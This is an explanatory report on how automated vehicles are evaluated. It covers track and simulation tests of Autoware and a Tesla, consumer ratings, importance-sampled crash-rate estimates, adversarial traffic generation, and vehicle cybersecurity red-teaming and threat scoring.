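A collision count can also leave out how a crash happened. In all six runs of two of the roundabout cases, the car under test went ahead of a merging vehicle, then braked almost to a stop just past the merge point, and the other vehicle hit it from behind. A human driver might have braked in time, but the simulated driver kept going, as the test rules require.

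Autoware.Universe drove strangely even in some of the runs it passed. When following another car at a steady speed, it typically left a gap of about 8.5 seconds, while the group considers 0.9 to 2.2 seconds normal. In 99 of the 150 crosswalk runs, it either waited at least five seconds after the pedestrian had cleared its path or still hadn't set off when the test ended. Such caution holds up traffic, and unexpected braking can get a car hit from behind. The test could hardly detect such a crash, because most cases involve only one other road user, with nobody behind the car.

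In other competencies, some passes included close calls. When a stopped car partly blocked the lane, the software drove past without stopping in a third of the runs, once clearing the car by only 24 centimetres. At the traffic light, it chose sensibly between stopping and going, but every time it stopped, it was beyond the stop line. The group counts both results as passes because the car hit nothing.

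The cut-in result has a different problem. At least 70 of the 108 runs were graded medium or high risk, which on the group's own scale means the car should have needed to brake at about 2 m/s² or more. Yet when the group analysed the runs afterwards, it found only two that needed more than 2 m/s². The software braked at about that rate every time, whatever the danger. The two calculations may rest on different assumptions, and neither is exact. In one run, the car avoided a crash by braking at about 2 m/s², although the later analysis put the required rate at 4.88 m/s². But if the later figures are closer to the truth, this competency was much easier to pass than its risk grades suggest.

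### Ten cases with a Tesla

A simulation that skips perception can't show whether a car will detect a child in the road. To test this, Liu and colleagues ran a Tesla Model 3 on a track, using the car's own cameras and software.

The testers used robotic targets in place of people and traffic. Each target is a dummy, in this case a car or a child, mounted on a low, motorised platform. If the car under test fails to stop, it knocks the dummy over and drives across the platform without serious damage to either. Precise satellite positioning on both the platform and the car lets the platform adjust its approach so each case starts with the right distance and speed. The testers added only the positioning unit to the Tesla, and the test system sent the car no information.

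The group tested whether the Tesla could handle another car turning left across its path and a child crossing away from a crosswalk. It ran five cases of each situation, with at least one at every risk level. The Tesla drove at about 20 mph and passed all ten.

The Tesla was running version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving, which is driver assistance despite its name because a human must supervise it. The ten passes therefore did not test driverless operation. They are also weak evidence about Tesla's current software, because the version is old and the same passes appear in the group's May 2025 paper.

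Ten passes are also weak evidence that a system is reliable. Suppose the cases had been ten independent random trials. If the car fails a share *p* of such cases, its chance of passing all ten is (1 − *p*)^10, which falls to 5% when *p* is 0.259. At 95% confidence, ten passes are therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to about 26%. For either competency alone, five passes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 45%. A tester would need 299 passes in a row to lower the limit to 1%.

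Even the 26% doesn't strictly apply, because the group picked these cases to span the risk levels, within the limits of its time and equipment, rather than at random. The cases were probably harder than a random sample of everyday encounters, but easier than a sample drawn only from high-risk cases.

The ten passes rule out a very bad system. Autoware.Universe collided in 55.6% of its runs with a left-turning car, and software that fails that often would pass five random trials in a row less than 2% of the time. For the pedestrian competency, the chance would be about one in 2,000. The comparison is rough because the two systems drove at different speeds and only the Tesla had to detect the targets itself. A small track test can distinguish poor systems from decent ones, but it takes far more trials to tell whether a system is decent or excellent.

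### What consumer ratings measure

Car buyers are more likely to encounter track testing through a New Car Assessment Programme (NCAP), which publishes safety ratings. Unlike the track tests that some governments require before approval, these ratings only inform buyers. Europe, China and Southeast Asia each have an NCAP, and IIHS, an insurers' institute, does similar work in the United States. Liu and colleagues argue that these programmes all check whether particular safety features work in predefined scenarios, which is too narrow for a Level 4 system.

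Euro NCAP grades driver assistance separately from its star ratings. Its *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) awards up to 100 points for how well the system assists and up to 100 for how well it keeps the driver involved, then counts only the lower score. A second set of points covers emergencies, including when the driver stops responding. A product name containing "assist" earns ten points, while one that suggests more automation than the system offers, such as "pilot" or "self-drive," earns none.

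These rules suit a system that needs a supervisor, but not a robotaxi, which would get a low grade however well it drove because it could earn hardly any points for keeping a driver involved. It is more dangerous to take a top grade as proof that the car can manage alone, because the grade means that the car and an attentive human work well together. IIHS's ratings of partly automated systems, which began in 2024, also focus on safeguards such as driver monitoring.

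ASEAN NCAP, the Southeast Asian programme, tests its more advanced category of driver assistance on public roads. Its *IVASA Evaluation Protocol for Intelligent Driving Assistance* covers Level 2 systems, and each car is tested on either a highway route or an urban one. The urban test consists of roundabouts and junctions, with and without other vehicles in the way. A car that completes a task unaided gets full marks, and one that asks the driver to take over generally gets 60%. Asking for help is reasonable for driver assistance, but a car with nobody at the wheel may have no one to ask.

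ASEAN NCAP also treats collisions far more leniently than the Michigan group does. A collision scores zero for that test condition only, and each urban condition is worth eight or nine points out of 100. An otherwise perfect car could crash once and still score 91, well above the 80 needed for the top rating of "Good." If a condition comes up several times during the drive, the testers drop the lowest 10% of its results (at least one), so a single crash might not affect the score. ASEAN NCAP is stricter about red lights, where a car must stop behind the line to get full marks. Autoware.Universe would lose points for overshooting the line on every stop, which the Michigan test allowed.

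The programme's independence also needs scrutiny. Liangjiang New Area's *Liangjiang enterprise aids ASEAN's first intelligent vehicle safety protocol* (2026) reports that a Malaysian road safety institute released it in July 2026 together with CAERI, an automotive engineering company based in Chongqing. CAERI developed the core technology and equipment for the tests, and it also sells testing services to Chinese carmakers going abroad. If those services help carmakers prepare for the programme's tests, CAERI has a conflict of interest, though that alone wouldn't make the ratings wrong.

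### Tuning to a known test

Developers can tune a system to a test they know in advance, and Euro NCAP admits that its ratings had this weakness. One of its representatives told Auto Express that there was "a formula to get five stars and everyone knows how to do it." Palao, Schram and colleagues explain in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* that a system optimised for a narrow set of tests can score highly and then do worse after small, realistic changes.

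One Euro NCAP test checks whether a car reacts properly when the vehicle in front brakes. The old version used one combination of speeds, one point of impact, two following distances and two rates of braking. An engineering team could practise each of the four resulting cases until the car got it right. The 2026 version has eleven speed combinations and seven points of impact. Euro NCAP can also add realistic complications, such as a different following distance, which it calls robustness layers. For some of these layers, the manufacturer predicts how its car will perform, and Euro NCAP checks the predictions with randomly selected tests.

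About 80% of the marks in the main crash-avoidance categories still come from the standard range of conditions, which carmakers know and can keep tuning their cars to. But as the range widens, tuning to the test becomes more like making the car safer, because the easiest way to pass hundreds of possible cases may be to build a system that brakes well. According to ETSC's *Euro NCAP* (2026), the programme is also moving one check from the track to public roads, where it will verify whether cars display the correct speed limit.

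Developers should use test results to fix their software. Autoware's engineers, for example, could use the Michigan results to make the software brake for pedestrians away from crosswalks. But a fix might work only for the tested distances and walking speeds. Testers can check for this by keeping some cases unpublished and comparing the car's scores on the published and unpublished cases. A car that passes every published case but fails a good share of the unpublished ones has probably been tuned to the test.

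The Michigan method is well suited to this check because it defines a whole range of possible cases, from which a tester can draw new ones for each car. New cases are especially important because the group published the code and data from its 2025 round, and any developer can practise on them. Even with new cases, software could learn to rely on the other car's behaviour in the cut-in, where that car always holds its speed and never reacts. The group's companion Driving Intelligence Test is harder to prepare for because it surrounds the car with simulated traffic that behaves differently on every lap.

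## How can simulated traffic estimate a crash rate?

A track test shows whether a car can handle the situations its testers chose, but not how often it would crash in ordinary traffic, where some situations are far more common than others and some arise from the car's own driving. The Driving Intelligence Test, the other half of the Michigan group's method, estimates that crash rate by running the driving software on laps of a simulated town with unusually dangerous traffic.

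The extra danger saves time because crashes are rare. Drivers in Michigan have about three crashes per million miles, so software that drove equally well would need nearly seven million simulated miles to crash 20 times.

### Simulated drivers who make mistakes

The test that Liu and colleagues described in May 2025 starts from ordinary traffic. Its simulated drivers follow the car ahead using the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula that calculates a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap in front. Another standard model determines when they change lanes.

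Engineers designed these models never to crash, so Liu and colleagues added human error. At any moment, a simulated driver has a small chance of failing to notice a nearby vehicle, traffic light or sign for a while. A driver who misses a car in the next lane may cut it off, and one who misses a red light may run it. The idea comes from research in which recognition errors, such as inattention, were the most common cause of crashes, at 41%.

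The group then tuned the chance of each kind of error until the simulated crashes resembled real ones. In each round, it could scale a chance by a factor of between half and two before running the traffic again. By the end, the simulated drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records for 2016 to 2021. The mix of crash types and locations was also close to the mix in Ann Arbor.

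The group tuned the errors on the same crash data that it used for the check, so this match shows that the tuning worked but is weaker evidence than it looks. A stronger check would be to tune the simulated traffic on one city's data and see whether it predicts the crashes in another. The group also had no real data to compare with the town's traffic density, speeds and waits at red lights.

### Counting a crash as a thousandth of a crash

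Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously in one of every 10,000 encounters on real roads, and the simulator raises this to one in ten. Dangerous cut-ins are then 1,000 times as common as on real roads, so a crash that follows one should count as a thousandth of a crash. This weight is the natural probability divided by the test probability, or 0.0001/0.1 = 0.001.

If the car crashes 20 times in 1,000 test encounters, always after a dangerous cut-in, the raw crash rate is 2%. Weighting each crash by 0.001 gives an estimate of 20 × 0.001/1,000, or 2 crashes per 100,000 encounters. The same estimate follows from the cut-ins themselves, because the car crashed in a fifth of the roughly 100 dangerous cut-ins in the test, and these occur in one in 10,000 encounters in ordinary traffic. If the test hadn't made dangerous cut-ins more frequent, the tester would need about a million encounters to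 see 20 crashes.

This is importance sampling, and its general form is:

P(A) ≈ (1/n) × Σ P(A | xᵢ) × W(xᵢ), with each xᵢ drawn from q

W(x) = P(x)/q(x) = ∏ [P(u(k) | s(k)) / q(u(k) | s(k))]

- A is a crash, and P(A) is the chance of one during an episode in natural traffic. An episode is one test drive, such as a lap of the town.
- n is the number of test episodes, and Σ adds up the results for every episode i from 1 to n.
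- xᵢ is the traffic in episode i, meaning where everyone starts and every move the other vehicles make.
- P(A | xᵢ) is the chance of a crash given that traffic. In practice, testers enter 1 if the car crashed and 0 if it didn't.
- P(x) is the probability of that traffic on real roads, q(x) is its probability in the test, and W(x) is the weight.
- s(k) is the position and speed of every vehicle at time step k, and u(k) is what the other vehicles do next. ∏ multiplies the ratios for all the time steps in the episode.

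Dividing P(A) by the length of an episode in miles gives a crash rate per mile. At most time steps the simulator doesn't alter the traffic, so P and q are equal and their ratio is 1. If it makes each of two moves in a lap 1,000 times too likely, the lap's weight is one in a million. The test can therefore explore chains of unlikely events without letting them dominate the estimate.

The estimate is right on average over many repeats (unbiased) only if the test can produce every kind of traffic in which the car might crash. Even then, a single run can be far off. In the cut-in example, ordinary encounters make up 90% of the test and 99.99% of real encounters, so each has a weight of about 1.11. One crash in an ordinary encounter would add 111 crashes per 100,000 to an estimate of 2. The method works well only when testers can predict most of the ways the car will crash.

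### Choosing the dangerous move

To make that prediction, the simulator gives a danger score to each possible move by each nearby vehicle. The score is the natural probability of the move multiplied by the chance that it would lead to a crash with the car under test. The testers can't see how the car makes decisions, so they use a stand-in model of a driver to estimate the chance of a crash. The simulator then alters the behaviour of only the vehicle with the highest total score.

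The formula for this step is wrong in the October 2026 methods paper. Equation 24 gives the test probability of the chosen vehicle's move as:

q(u | s) = ε × V(u | s)/C(s), with ε = 3,000

Here V is the danger score of move u, and C is the sum of the scores for all of that vehicle's moves. Dividing by C makes the scores add up to 1, so multiplying by 3,000 makes them add up to 3,000, and a set of probabilities has to add up to 1. The paper credits its setting to Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, but that study has a different formula:

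q(u | s) = ε × P(u | s) + (1 − ε) × V(u | s)/C(s)

In this version ε is a share, and Feng and colleagues tried 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. At 0.5, the chosen vehicle drives naturally half the time and selects its moves using the danger scores the other half. The stand-in model makes mistakes, and without the natural driving, the vehicle would never make a move at a critical moment if the model had wrongly scored that move as harmless. The test would then miss any crash the move caused.

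The May 2025 paper has the same misprint but explains where the 3,000 comes from. The simulator multiplies the natural probability of each predicted type of collision by 3,000, up to a cap of 0.1 at intersections and 0.01 elsewhere. At an intersection, an event with a natural probability of one in 10,000 would reach 0.3, but the cap cuts it to 0.1, which gives the weight of 0.001 in the example. So the mistake is probably in the write-up, not the software. Anyone repeating the test should still work from the group's public code.

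### Does the shortcut give the right answer?

Feng and colleagues checked the method by estimating the same crash rates with and without the extra danger. They used a simulated highway and two simple driving models, and split the driving into 400-metre tests.

For the safer model, estimating the crash rate to within 30% took 141 million tests in ordinary traffic, or about 35 million miles, but only 23,200 tests in the altered traffic, or under 6,000 miles. The two estimates agreed within that margin, at about one crash per 1.54 million miles, and so did the rates for each of five crash types. The simulator had changed less than 2% of the moves that nearby vehicles made.

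This is good evidence for the mathematics but no evidence about real highways, because the benchmark was another simulation with the same simulated drivers. The weighting removes the distortion that the testers added on purpose, but not any difference between their simulated ordinary traffic and real traffic.

### A thousand times the human crash rate

The group applied the test to Autoware.Universe, the open-source driving system from its track-style tests. The route ran through a simulated copy of Mcity, with traffic lights, an unprotected left turn and several roundabouts. Each lap ended when the car finished or crashed. Over about 3,500 laps and 936 hours of running time, Liu and colleagues estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate of 3 per million. The crashes included head-on, sideswipe, angle and rear-end collisions. Some were bumps at under 5 mph, which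 official crash records often miss, but those omissions are unlikely to explain a thousandfold difference.

The October 2026 paper repeats these figures from May 2025, so they describe fairly old software. They are also little evidence of how well the method would measure a good system. At Autoware's rate, a car in ordinary simulated traffic would crash 20 times in about 6,600 miles, so the testers could have estimated the rate without importance sampling.

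The group's earlier paper on its simulator, *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025), gave different numbers. It reported that Autoware crashed 4.16 times per 1,000 miles over about 6,000 laps. That is about 2,000 times the human rate, which the paper put at 1.86 crashes per million miles. Both papers give 936 hours on the same type of server, so they probably describe the same run. The group doesn't explain why the numbers changed. One possible reason is that the later analysis leaves out laps in which the simulator malfunctioned or the car got stuck. If that accounts for all the missing laps, something went wrong in about 40% of the original laps.

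The revision halved the ratio between Autoware's crash rate and a human driver's, but it did not change the verdict on Autoware. A change that large could decide whether a system with a crash rate close to the human rate passed.

### Three faults

The test also found specific faults in Autoware. In one small roundabout, an entering vehicle sometimes strayed slightly into the car's path. When the car planned a new path around it, a software error made the car stop permanently. This happened only when the two vehicles were in a particular relative position, so a tester with a fixed list of scenarios could easily have missed it. The group reported the fault, and Autoware's developers fixed it. The analysis excludes laps in which the car got stuck, so a fault like this may hardly affect the crash rate.

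Another fault caused several crashes. When Autoware had the right of way, it didn't slow down for an aggressive driver approaching from a side road or entering a roundabout. It reacted only after the other vehicle was in its path. Autoware was following the rules, but a careful human would have anticipated the collision.

The third fault made the car stop in the middle of an intersection while turning left on a green light. The car was yielding to a cross-street vehicle that had a red light, because its prediction software ignored traffic lights and assumed the vehicle would drive straight through. Autoware's manual already listed this limitation.

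Simulated traffic can also show how a car's caution affects the drivers behind it. Sun and colleagues describe a run in which a vehicle cut in and Autoware braked to a stop. When the road cleared, Autoware pulled away so slowly that the car behind ran into it. The same behavior would have passed the group's cut-in test, which has only one other vehicle and none following.

### Vehicles trained to cause crashes

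Other researchers skip the weighting and red-team the car in simulation by training the surrounding traffic to make it crash. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Team Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Braking Scenario*, began with a driving model that crashed in 5% of tests when the vehicle ahead braked suddenly. They then trained software to control nearby vehicles, rewarding it for endangering the car. Their rules blocked illegal moves and deliberate ramming, so the attacking vehicles had to crowd the car and interfere with its escape. One attacker raised the collision rate to 75%, and several together raised it to 85%.

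The 85% figure depends heavily on the attackers. The team trained them with four algorithms, and against a single attacker the same car crashed in 37%, 50%, 52% or 75% of tests, depending on the algorithm. The attackers could also share information, which human drivers can't do. Every test began with an emergency, so even the original 5% isn't a crash rate for everyday driving.

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) shows the same problem in a commercial system for driverless trucks. In the test, a car cuts in front of the truck while the simulator adds errors to the truck's estimate of the car's position. With random errors, the truck had no collisions in 2,000 runs. By the rule of three, its collision rate for that manoeuvre and level of error is probably below 0.15%.

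The team then used two methods to search for errors that would cause a collision. In adaptive stress testing, a learning algorithm earns rewards for causing collisions with errors that are as likely as possible. It caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs. The other method repeatedly retrains a generative model on the most dangerous errors it has produced so far, and it caused collisions in 3.1% of 300 runs. During preparation, changing only the stress test's learning rate moved the failure rate between 3% and 96%.

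| System | Crashes during the search or altered test | Crashes without it |
|---|---|---|
| Highway driving model (Feng and colleagues) | 4.6% of 400-metre drives | About one per 1.54 million miles |
| Emergency-braking model (Chen and colleagues) | 75% with one attacker, 85% with several | 5% |
| Truck, adaptive stress testing (Warner and colleagues) | 94.6% | None in 2,000 runs |
| Truck, generative search (Warner and colleagues) | 3.1% | None in 2,000 runs |

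The 4.6% chance of a crash in 400 metres in the top row is about one crash every five and a half miles. Taken as a crash rate, that would be nearly 300,000 times too high. Feng and colleagues could correct it because they knew the natural and test probabilities of every move they altered. Chen and colleagues don't know how often real drivers would behave like their attackers, so they have no natural probability to put in the formula.

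Warner and colleagues have a formula for how likely each error is, but adaptive stress testing still tends to find one way of causing a collision and repeat it. If the search never tries the other ways, the estimate will leave them out however the results are weighted.

The failures are still useful to engineers. Adaptive stress testing found collisions for about two cents of computing each, while ordinary simulation ran for 26 hours and found none. The generative search caused nine collisions. The truck could not physically have braked hard enough to avoid four of them, and the team attributes the other five to the planning software, so a developer would start there.

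A failure in simulation may not call for a fix to the driving system if another vehicle caused it by behaving in a way that is unlikely on real roads. In *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared two earlier crash generators with reconstructions of real crashes. Vehicles in the real crashes typically slowed more and more sharply as the impact approached, while those in the generated crashes mostly kept accelerating into the conflict. The generated vehicles also left the road more often than vehicles in the team's own simulations.

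The team's own generator, CrashSim, finds a real crash that resembles the current scene and uses it to guide the simulation. The team used it to make more than 4,000 crashes and near-crashes, with a mix of types close to that in American crash records. Differences in safety among five planning systems were much clearer in these scenarios than in ordinary driving scenes. The scenarios are a fairer test than earlier ones, but they don't yield a crash rate either, because they contain no information about how many miles are driven between crashes.

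### What the simulated town leaves out

Like the group's other simulated tests, the Autoware run bypassed perception, so the estimate leaves out any crash that begins with the car missing a cyclist or detecting an obstacle that isn't there. A car that can't detect standing water could pass this test. Warner and colleagues go a little further by making the truck's information inaccurate, but that information always includes the other vehicle's presence.

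The simulated people are another weak point. In 2021, Feng and colleagues tried the Intelligent Driver Model on a simulated highway, with settings fitted to recorded driving. They advised against using such models directly for this kind of test because the speeds and gaps it produced were so unnatural. Yet according to the May 2025 account, the Autoware run used that model for car-following, with the human errors added. The October 2026 methods paper says instead that the group used its own methods based on recorded driving, but it reports the same results.

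Unrealistic simulated road users would matter more in a test of a good system. Autoware caused many problems itself, but most crashes of an excellent car might start with someone else's mistake. If simulated drivers ran red lights twice as often as real ones, the estimated rate of crashes with red-light runners would roughly double. Real people may also treat a robotaxi differently from an ordinary car, for instance by stepping in front of it because they expect it to stop, and crash records from human traffic can't capture that difference.

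Sensor simulation would address the gap in perception. It generates the camera images and laser measurements that a car would receive in the simulated town, so it tests the whole driving system. The Michigan group's simulator can already connect to CARLA, an open-source program that does this, but the Autoware run didn't use simulated sensors. The group can also put a real car on its test track and surround it with virtual traffic. It tried this with a Lincoln running Autoware. In one lap, a virtual vehicle ran a red light, and the Lincoln braked but still hit it. The equipment can draw virtual vehicles into the car's camera images, but in these laps the group again gave Autoware the vehicles' positions directly.

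World models might cover both gaps at once. These generative AI systems produce video of a drive as it unfolds, including what other road users do and what the car's cameras see. Sun and colleagues warn that the simulated road users behave less realistically, and break the laws of physics more often, as a run gets longer. These errors may be tolerable in a cut-in that lasts a few seconds, but estimating a crash rate requires simulating whole trips. The weighting also requires the natural probability of each move, which a world model may not provide.

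In October 2026, Liu and colleagues still listed sensor simulation and world models as future extensions of their test. The year's advances were smaller, such as the truck study's work on position errors and CrashSim's more lifelike crashes, and neither project estimated a crash rate.

### Getting hold of the software

Liu and colleagues chose Autoware partly because it is among the most accessible systems for researchers. An outsider testing a robotaxi this way would need a working copy of its software that can receive simulated traffic and send back driving commands, and companies rarely provide one.

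The technical obstacles look manageable for some systems. Warner and colleagues connected their search to the truck software through a messaging program, without having to modify the planner. A robotaxi company could keep its software on its own servers and let a tester send in simulated traffic from outside, but the tester would need some proof that the cars run the same version. This is harder for a system that turns camera images directly into steering, because it may have no input for a list of vehicle positions. The tester would then need simulated sensors realistic enough that the developer couldn't blame a failure on the simulated images.

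For now, outsiders mostly get access through partnerships. The Dutch research institute TNO turns recordings of real traffic into virtual test scenarios, and *Safety assessment of automated driving* presents TNO's methods as a basis for government type approval. In August 2026, TNO announced a partnership with Einride and the truck maker DAF to fit Einride's driving system to DAF's vehicles. TNO may learn a lot about the system from this work, but the partnership also gives it an interest in the system's success.

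The truck study has a similar weakness, because three of its authors work for the truck developer Torc. The paper attributes the 2,000 runs without a collision to the planner's "already high reliability." But those runs cover one manoeuvre, the cut-in, and a fleet that met 1,000 such cut-ins a day could still have more than one collision daily.

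## How do security red teams test a vehicle?

The truck study disturbed a simulated truck's information about nearby traffic until the truck crashed. A security red team checks whether a person could cause such errors on purpose or find an easier way in, such as a stolen password or a forged software update. The team acts as an attacker so that the developer can fix weaknesses before a real attacker uses them. Penetration testing is the part of this work that involves breaking into computers and networks.

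The procedure comes from cybersecurity. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, argue that anyone testing an AI system should adopt it, because attackers target the weakest component, whether it is an AI model or ordinary software. They cite a review of 69 papers on cybersecurity red teams and 99 on AI red teams. None of the cybersecurity papers described an attack on an AI component. All the AI papers did, but none described agreeing on the terms of the test beforehand or scanning the rest of the system. If robotaxi testing were split the same way, one team would attack the camera software and another the network, and nobody would look for an attack that combined the two.

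### Agreeing what the team may attack

Suppose a robotaxi company hires a red team. The two first agree on the scope, which lists the systems the team may attack. It might include the car's computers, the passenger app and the remote-assistance office, but exclude a supplier's servers, which the company has no right to let anyone attack. The rules of engagement then set out how the team must behave. They might require the team to test on a closed track without passengers, delete any trip records it obtains, and phone a named engineer at once if it finds something that endangers cars already in service.

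The results apply only to what is in scope. If the scope excludes remote assistance, a report of no vulnerabilities provides no evidence about the security of remote assistance. Because the evaluation is contracted, the developer makes the final decision on what the scope includes.

The two sides also decide how much the team will know about the car at the start. A black-box test is closer to an outsider's position, but a real attacker may have a year to study the car, while the team may have only three weeks. Giving the team design documents makes up for some of that difference.

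### Scoring one threat

The team can't attack everything, so it needs to rank the possible attacks. The usual method is the threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) in ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for vehicle cybersecurity. Where UN Regulation 155 applies, manufacturers need a risk assessment to get a vehicle approved.

The standard illustrates the method with a headlamp system, and *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (Marques, Villela and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the example.

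| Step | Entry for the headlamp |
|---|---|
| Asset | The message that tells the headlamp to switch on or off |
| Damage scenario | The lights go out at night and the car hits a tree |
| Impact | Severe, for safety |
| Threat scenario | An attacker forges the message |
| Attack path | From Bluetooth to the navigation unit, then through the gateway to the lamp's switch |
| Attack feasibility | Medium |
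| Risk value | 4 on a scale of 1 to 5 |
| Treatment | A choice between avoiding, reducing, sharing and accepting the risk |

The risk value comes from a grid that combines impact with feasibility. For a severe impact, the risk is 2 if feasibility is very low and rises by one with each step up in feasibility, to 5. A negligible impact always gives a risk of 1. The standard's other headlamp threat, which would leave the lights stuck on low beam, has a moderate impact and low feasibility, so its risk is 2.

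Feasibility is harder to judge than impact. In one of the standard's three example approaches, the analyst adds up points for five kinds of difficulty. A total of 13 or less means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. Marques and colleagues don't give the points behind the headlamp's medium rating, but the first column of scores below would produce it. The other two columns show the scores if the attack takes longer to develop, or if someone publishes the method.

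| Factor | Up to a month's work | Up to six months' work | After publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 4 | 17 | 1 (up to a week) |
| Expertise | 6 (expert) | 6 | 3 (proficient) |
| Knowledge of the system | 3 (restricted) | 3 | 0 (public) |
| Window of opportunity | 1 (easy) | 1 | 1 |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 27 | 5 |
| Feasibility | Medium | Very low | High |
| Risk value | 4 | 2 | 5 |

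The risk for the same headlamp ranges from 2 to 5 across the columns. Breier and Hou (2026) found similar variation in *Automotive Hardware Attacks* when they scored attacks on vehicle chips. One attack could get any of the four feasibility ratings, depending on who the attacker was and whether the method was already known.

The standard's other two approaches have the opposite problem, because they rate every attack that needs physical access as very low in feasibility, however poor the design. Breier and Hou point out that extracting a fleet-wide key through an open debugging port gets the same rating as extracting one from a well-protected chip. This seems a bad fit for robotaxis, where strangers ride with no driver present.

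Marques and colleagues also tried their own method, which takes the likelihood of an attack and the skill it requires from a public catalogue. It gave the forged headlamp message a risk of 3 instead of 4. They suggest their figure may be more realistic, but neither number can be checked because nobody has measured how often such attacks succeed. The scores are reasonable for deciding what to test first, but much weaker as a measure of the car's safety.

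*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) applies the method to the perception software of Level 3 and Level 4 cars. In one entry, a sticker on a vehicle makes the software detect an empty road. The paper rates the impact as high, the feasibility as medium because the attacker has to get close, and the overall risk as high. It also rates slipping manipulated images into the software's training data as easy, though that surely depends on whether the developer accepts images from outsiders.

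### Where an attacker could get in

The headlamp has one function, but an automated driving system (ADS) depends on equipment well beyond the car.

| Target | What an attacker might change | Typical defences |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors and perception | What the car detects around it | Several kinds of sensor; checks that objects move plausibly |
| Vehicle network | Messages between the car's computers | Authenticated messages; limits on message volume |
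| Remote assistance | What the agent sees, or the guidance the car receives | Strong logins; the car's own checks on guidance; a safe stop if the link fails |
| Cloud services | Fleet data and instructions | Encryption; strict access control; audit logs |
| Software updates | The driving software itself | Proof of the software's origin; an integrity check at start-up |

*Risk Assessment and Threat Modeling for safe autonomous driving technology* (Wong Paz, Balan and colleagues, 2025) recommends most of these defences. It also recommends that the car slow down gradually or hand over to a prepared human during an attack. This works for a robotaxi only if the vehicle can stop safely by itself.

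Features meant for mechanics and engineers deserve particular attention. Of the ten published attacks on vehicle components that Breier and Hou examined, seven involved a mechanism for debugging, programming, start-up, diagnosis or updates, and only four included an attack on the encryption calculations. These findings suggest that a team should check such mechanisms before it tries to break the encryption, although ten published studies are not a random sample of attacks.

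If the defences fail, the operator may still be able to detect the attack. The US Department of Transportation's *A Cybersecurity-Enhanced Connected and Automated Vehicle System Achieved up to 96 Percent* (2026) reports detection accuracy of up to 96% on data from a Michigan roundabout. Even at that accuracy, most alarms could be false, because real attacks are rare. If a detector missed 4% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of the vehicles not under attack, and one vehicle in 10,000 was under attack, it would raise about 400 false alarms for every attack it caught.

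### What the hackers at Pwn2Own attacked

The results of private penetration tests usually stay confidential, but Pwn2Own Automotive is a public contest that pays researchers to break into vehicle technology using flaws the makers don't yet know about. At the latest contest, held over three days in January 2026, contestants demonstrated 76 such flaws and won $1,047,000, according to *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026* (Childs, 2026). The top team, Fuzzware.io, won $215,500.

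Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Automotive 2025 Day Three and Final Results* reports 49 flaws and $886,250 in payments for 2025. The following year, the number of flaws rose by 55%, while the average payment per flaw fell from about $18,100 to $13,800. The targets and prizes also changed, so the increase doesn't mean that vehicles became less secure.

VicOne's *Tesla and Alpitronic Named Title Sponsors for Pwn2Own Automotive 2026* lists six categories in which contestants scored points: Tesla, in-vehicle infotainment, two classes of electric-car charger, charging-network software, and operating systems. SecurityWeek reported operating-system prizes of up to $60,000. Teams earned less for a flaw that was already known or that another team had already used. On the last day, a new flaw in an Alpine infotainment unit was worth $5,000, and a repeated one was worth $2,500.

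None of the six categories is an ADS. All 13 last-day attempts that Childs describes targeted infotainment units or chargers. In one, a team from the Finnish company Juurin took over an Alpitronic charger, installed a playable copy of the video game *Doom* and won $20,000.

An infotainment flaw could still matter to a robotaxi, as in the headlamp example, where the attacker gets in through the navigation unit. But a contestant could win a prize for controlling the infotainment unit alone, without reaching the steering or brakes. The contest therefore shows that the first step of such an attack is often possible, but gives little evidence about the later steps. The contest categories closest to an ADS were Tesla, whose cars have driver assistance, and operating systems, which a driving computer also needs.

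Tesla and Alpitronic sponsored the contest and had products among the targets, so it is not fully independent of them. But contestants got a charger to run *Doom* in front of an audience, and a sponsor would find a public result like that hard to play down.

### Attacks on what the car sees

An attacker can mislead a car's perception without breaking into its systems. Researchers have tried this with altered signs, projected images, lasers and sound, which can disturb a camera's stabiliser. Chakraborty and Chen (2024), in *Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles*, sorted the attacks in 56 papers from 2017 to 2023 into eight kinds and scored how likely an attacker would be to use each. To get each score, they rated three qualities at one-third, two-thirds or one and multiplied the ratings.

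| Kind of attack | Easy to set up | Hard to notice | Cheap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed picture of a car or person | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch on an object | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Camouflage covering an object | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Specially shaped object | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.33 |
| Electromagnetic interference | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.07 |
| Projected light | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.04 |
| Laser or infrared light | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.04 |
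| Sound | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.04 |

The ranking is a reasonable rough guide to which attacks are convenient. One laser attack needed about $10,000 of conspicuous equipment, while anyone can print a picture. But the score should not be read as a probability, because a 1 would then mean the attack is certain to happen. The score also leaves out whether an attack works and how much harm it would do, so a printed picture that never fooled a car would still score 1. Chakraborty and Chen call their marks subjective and plan to add four more factors, including effectiveness.

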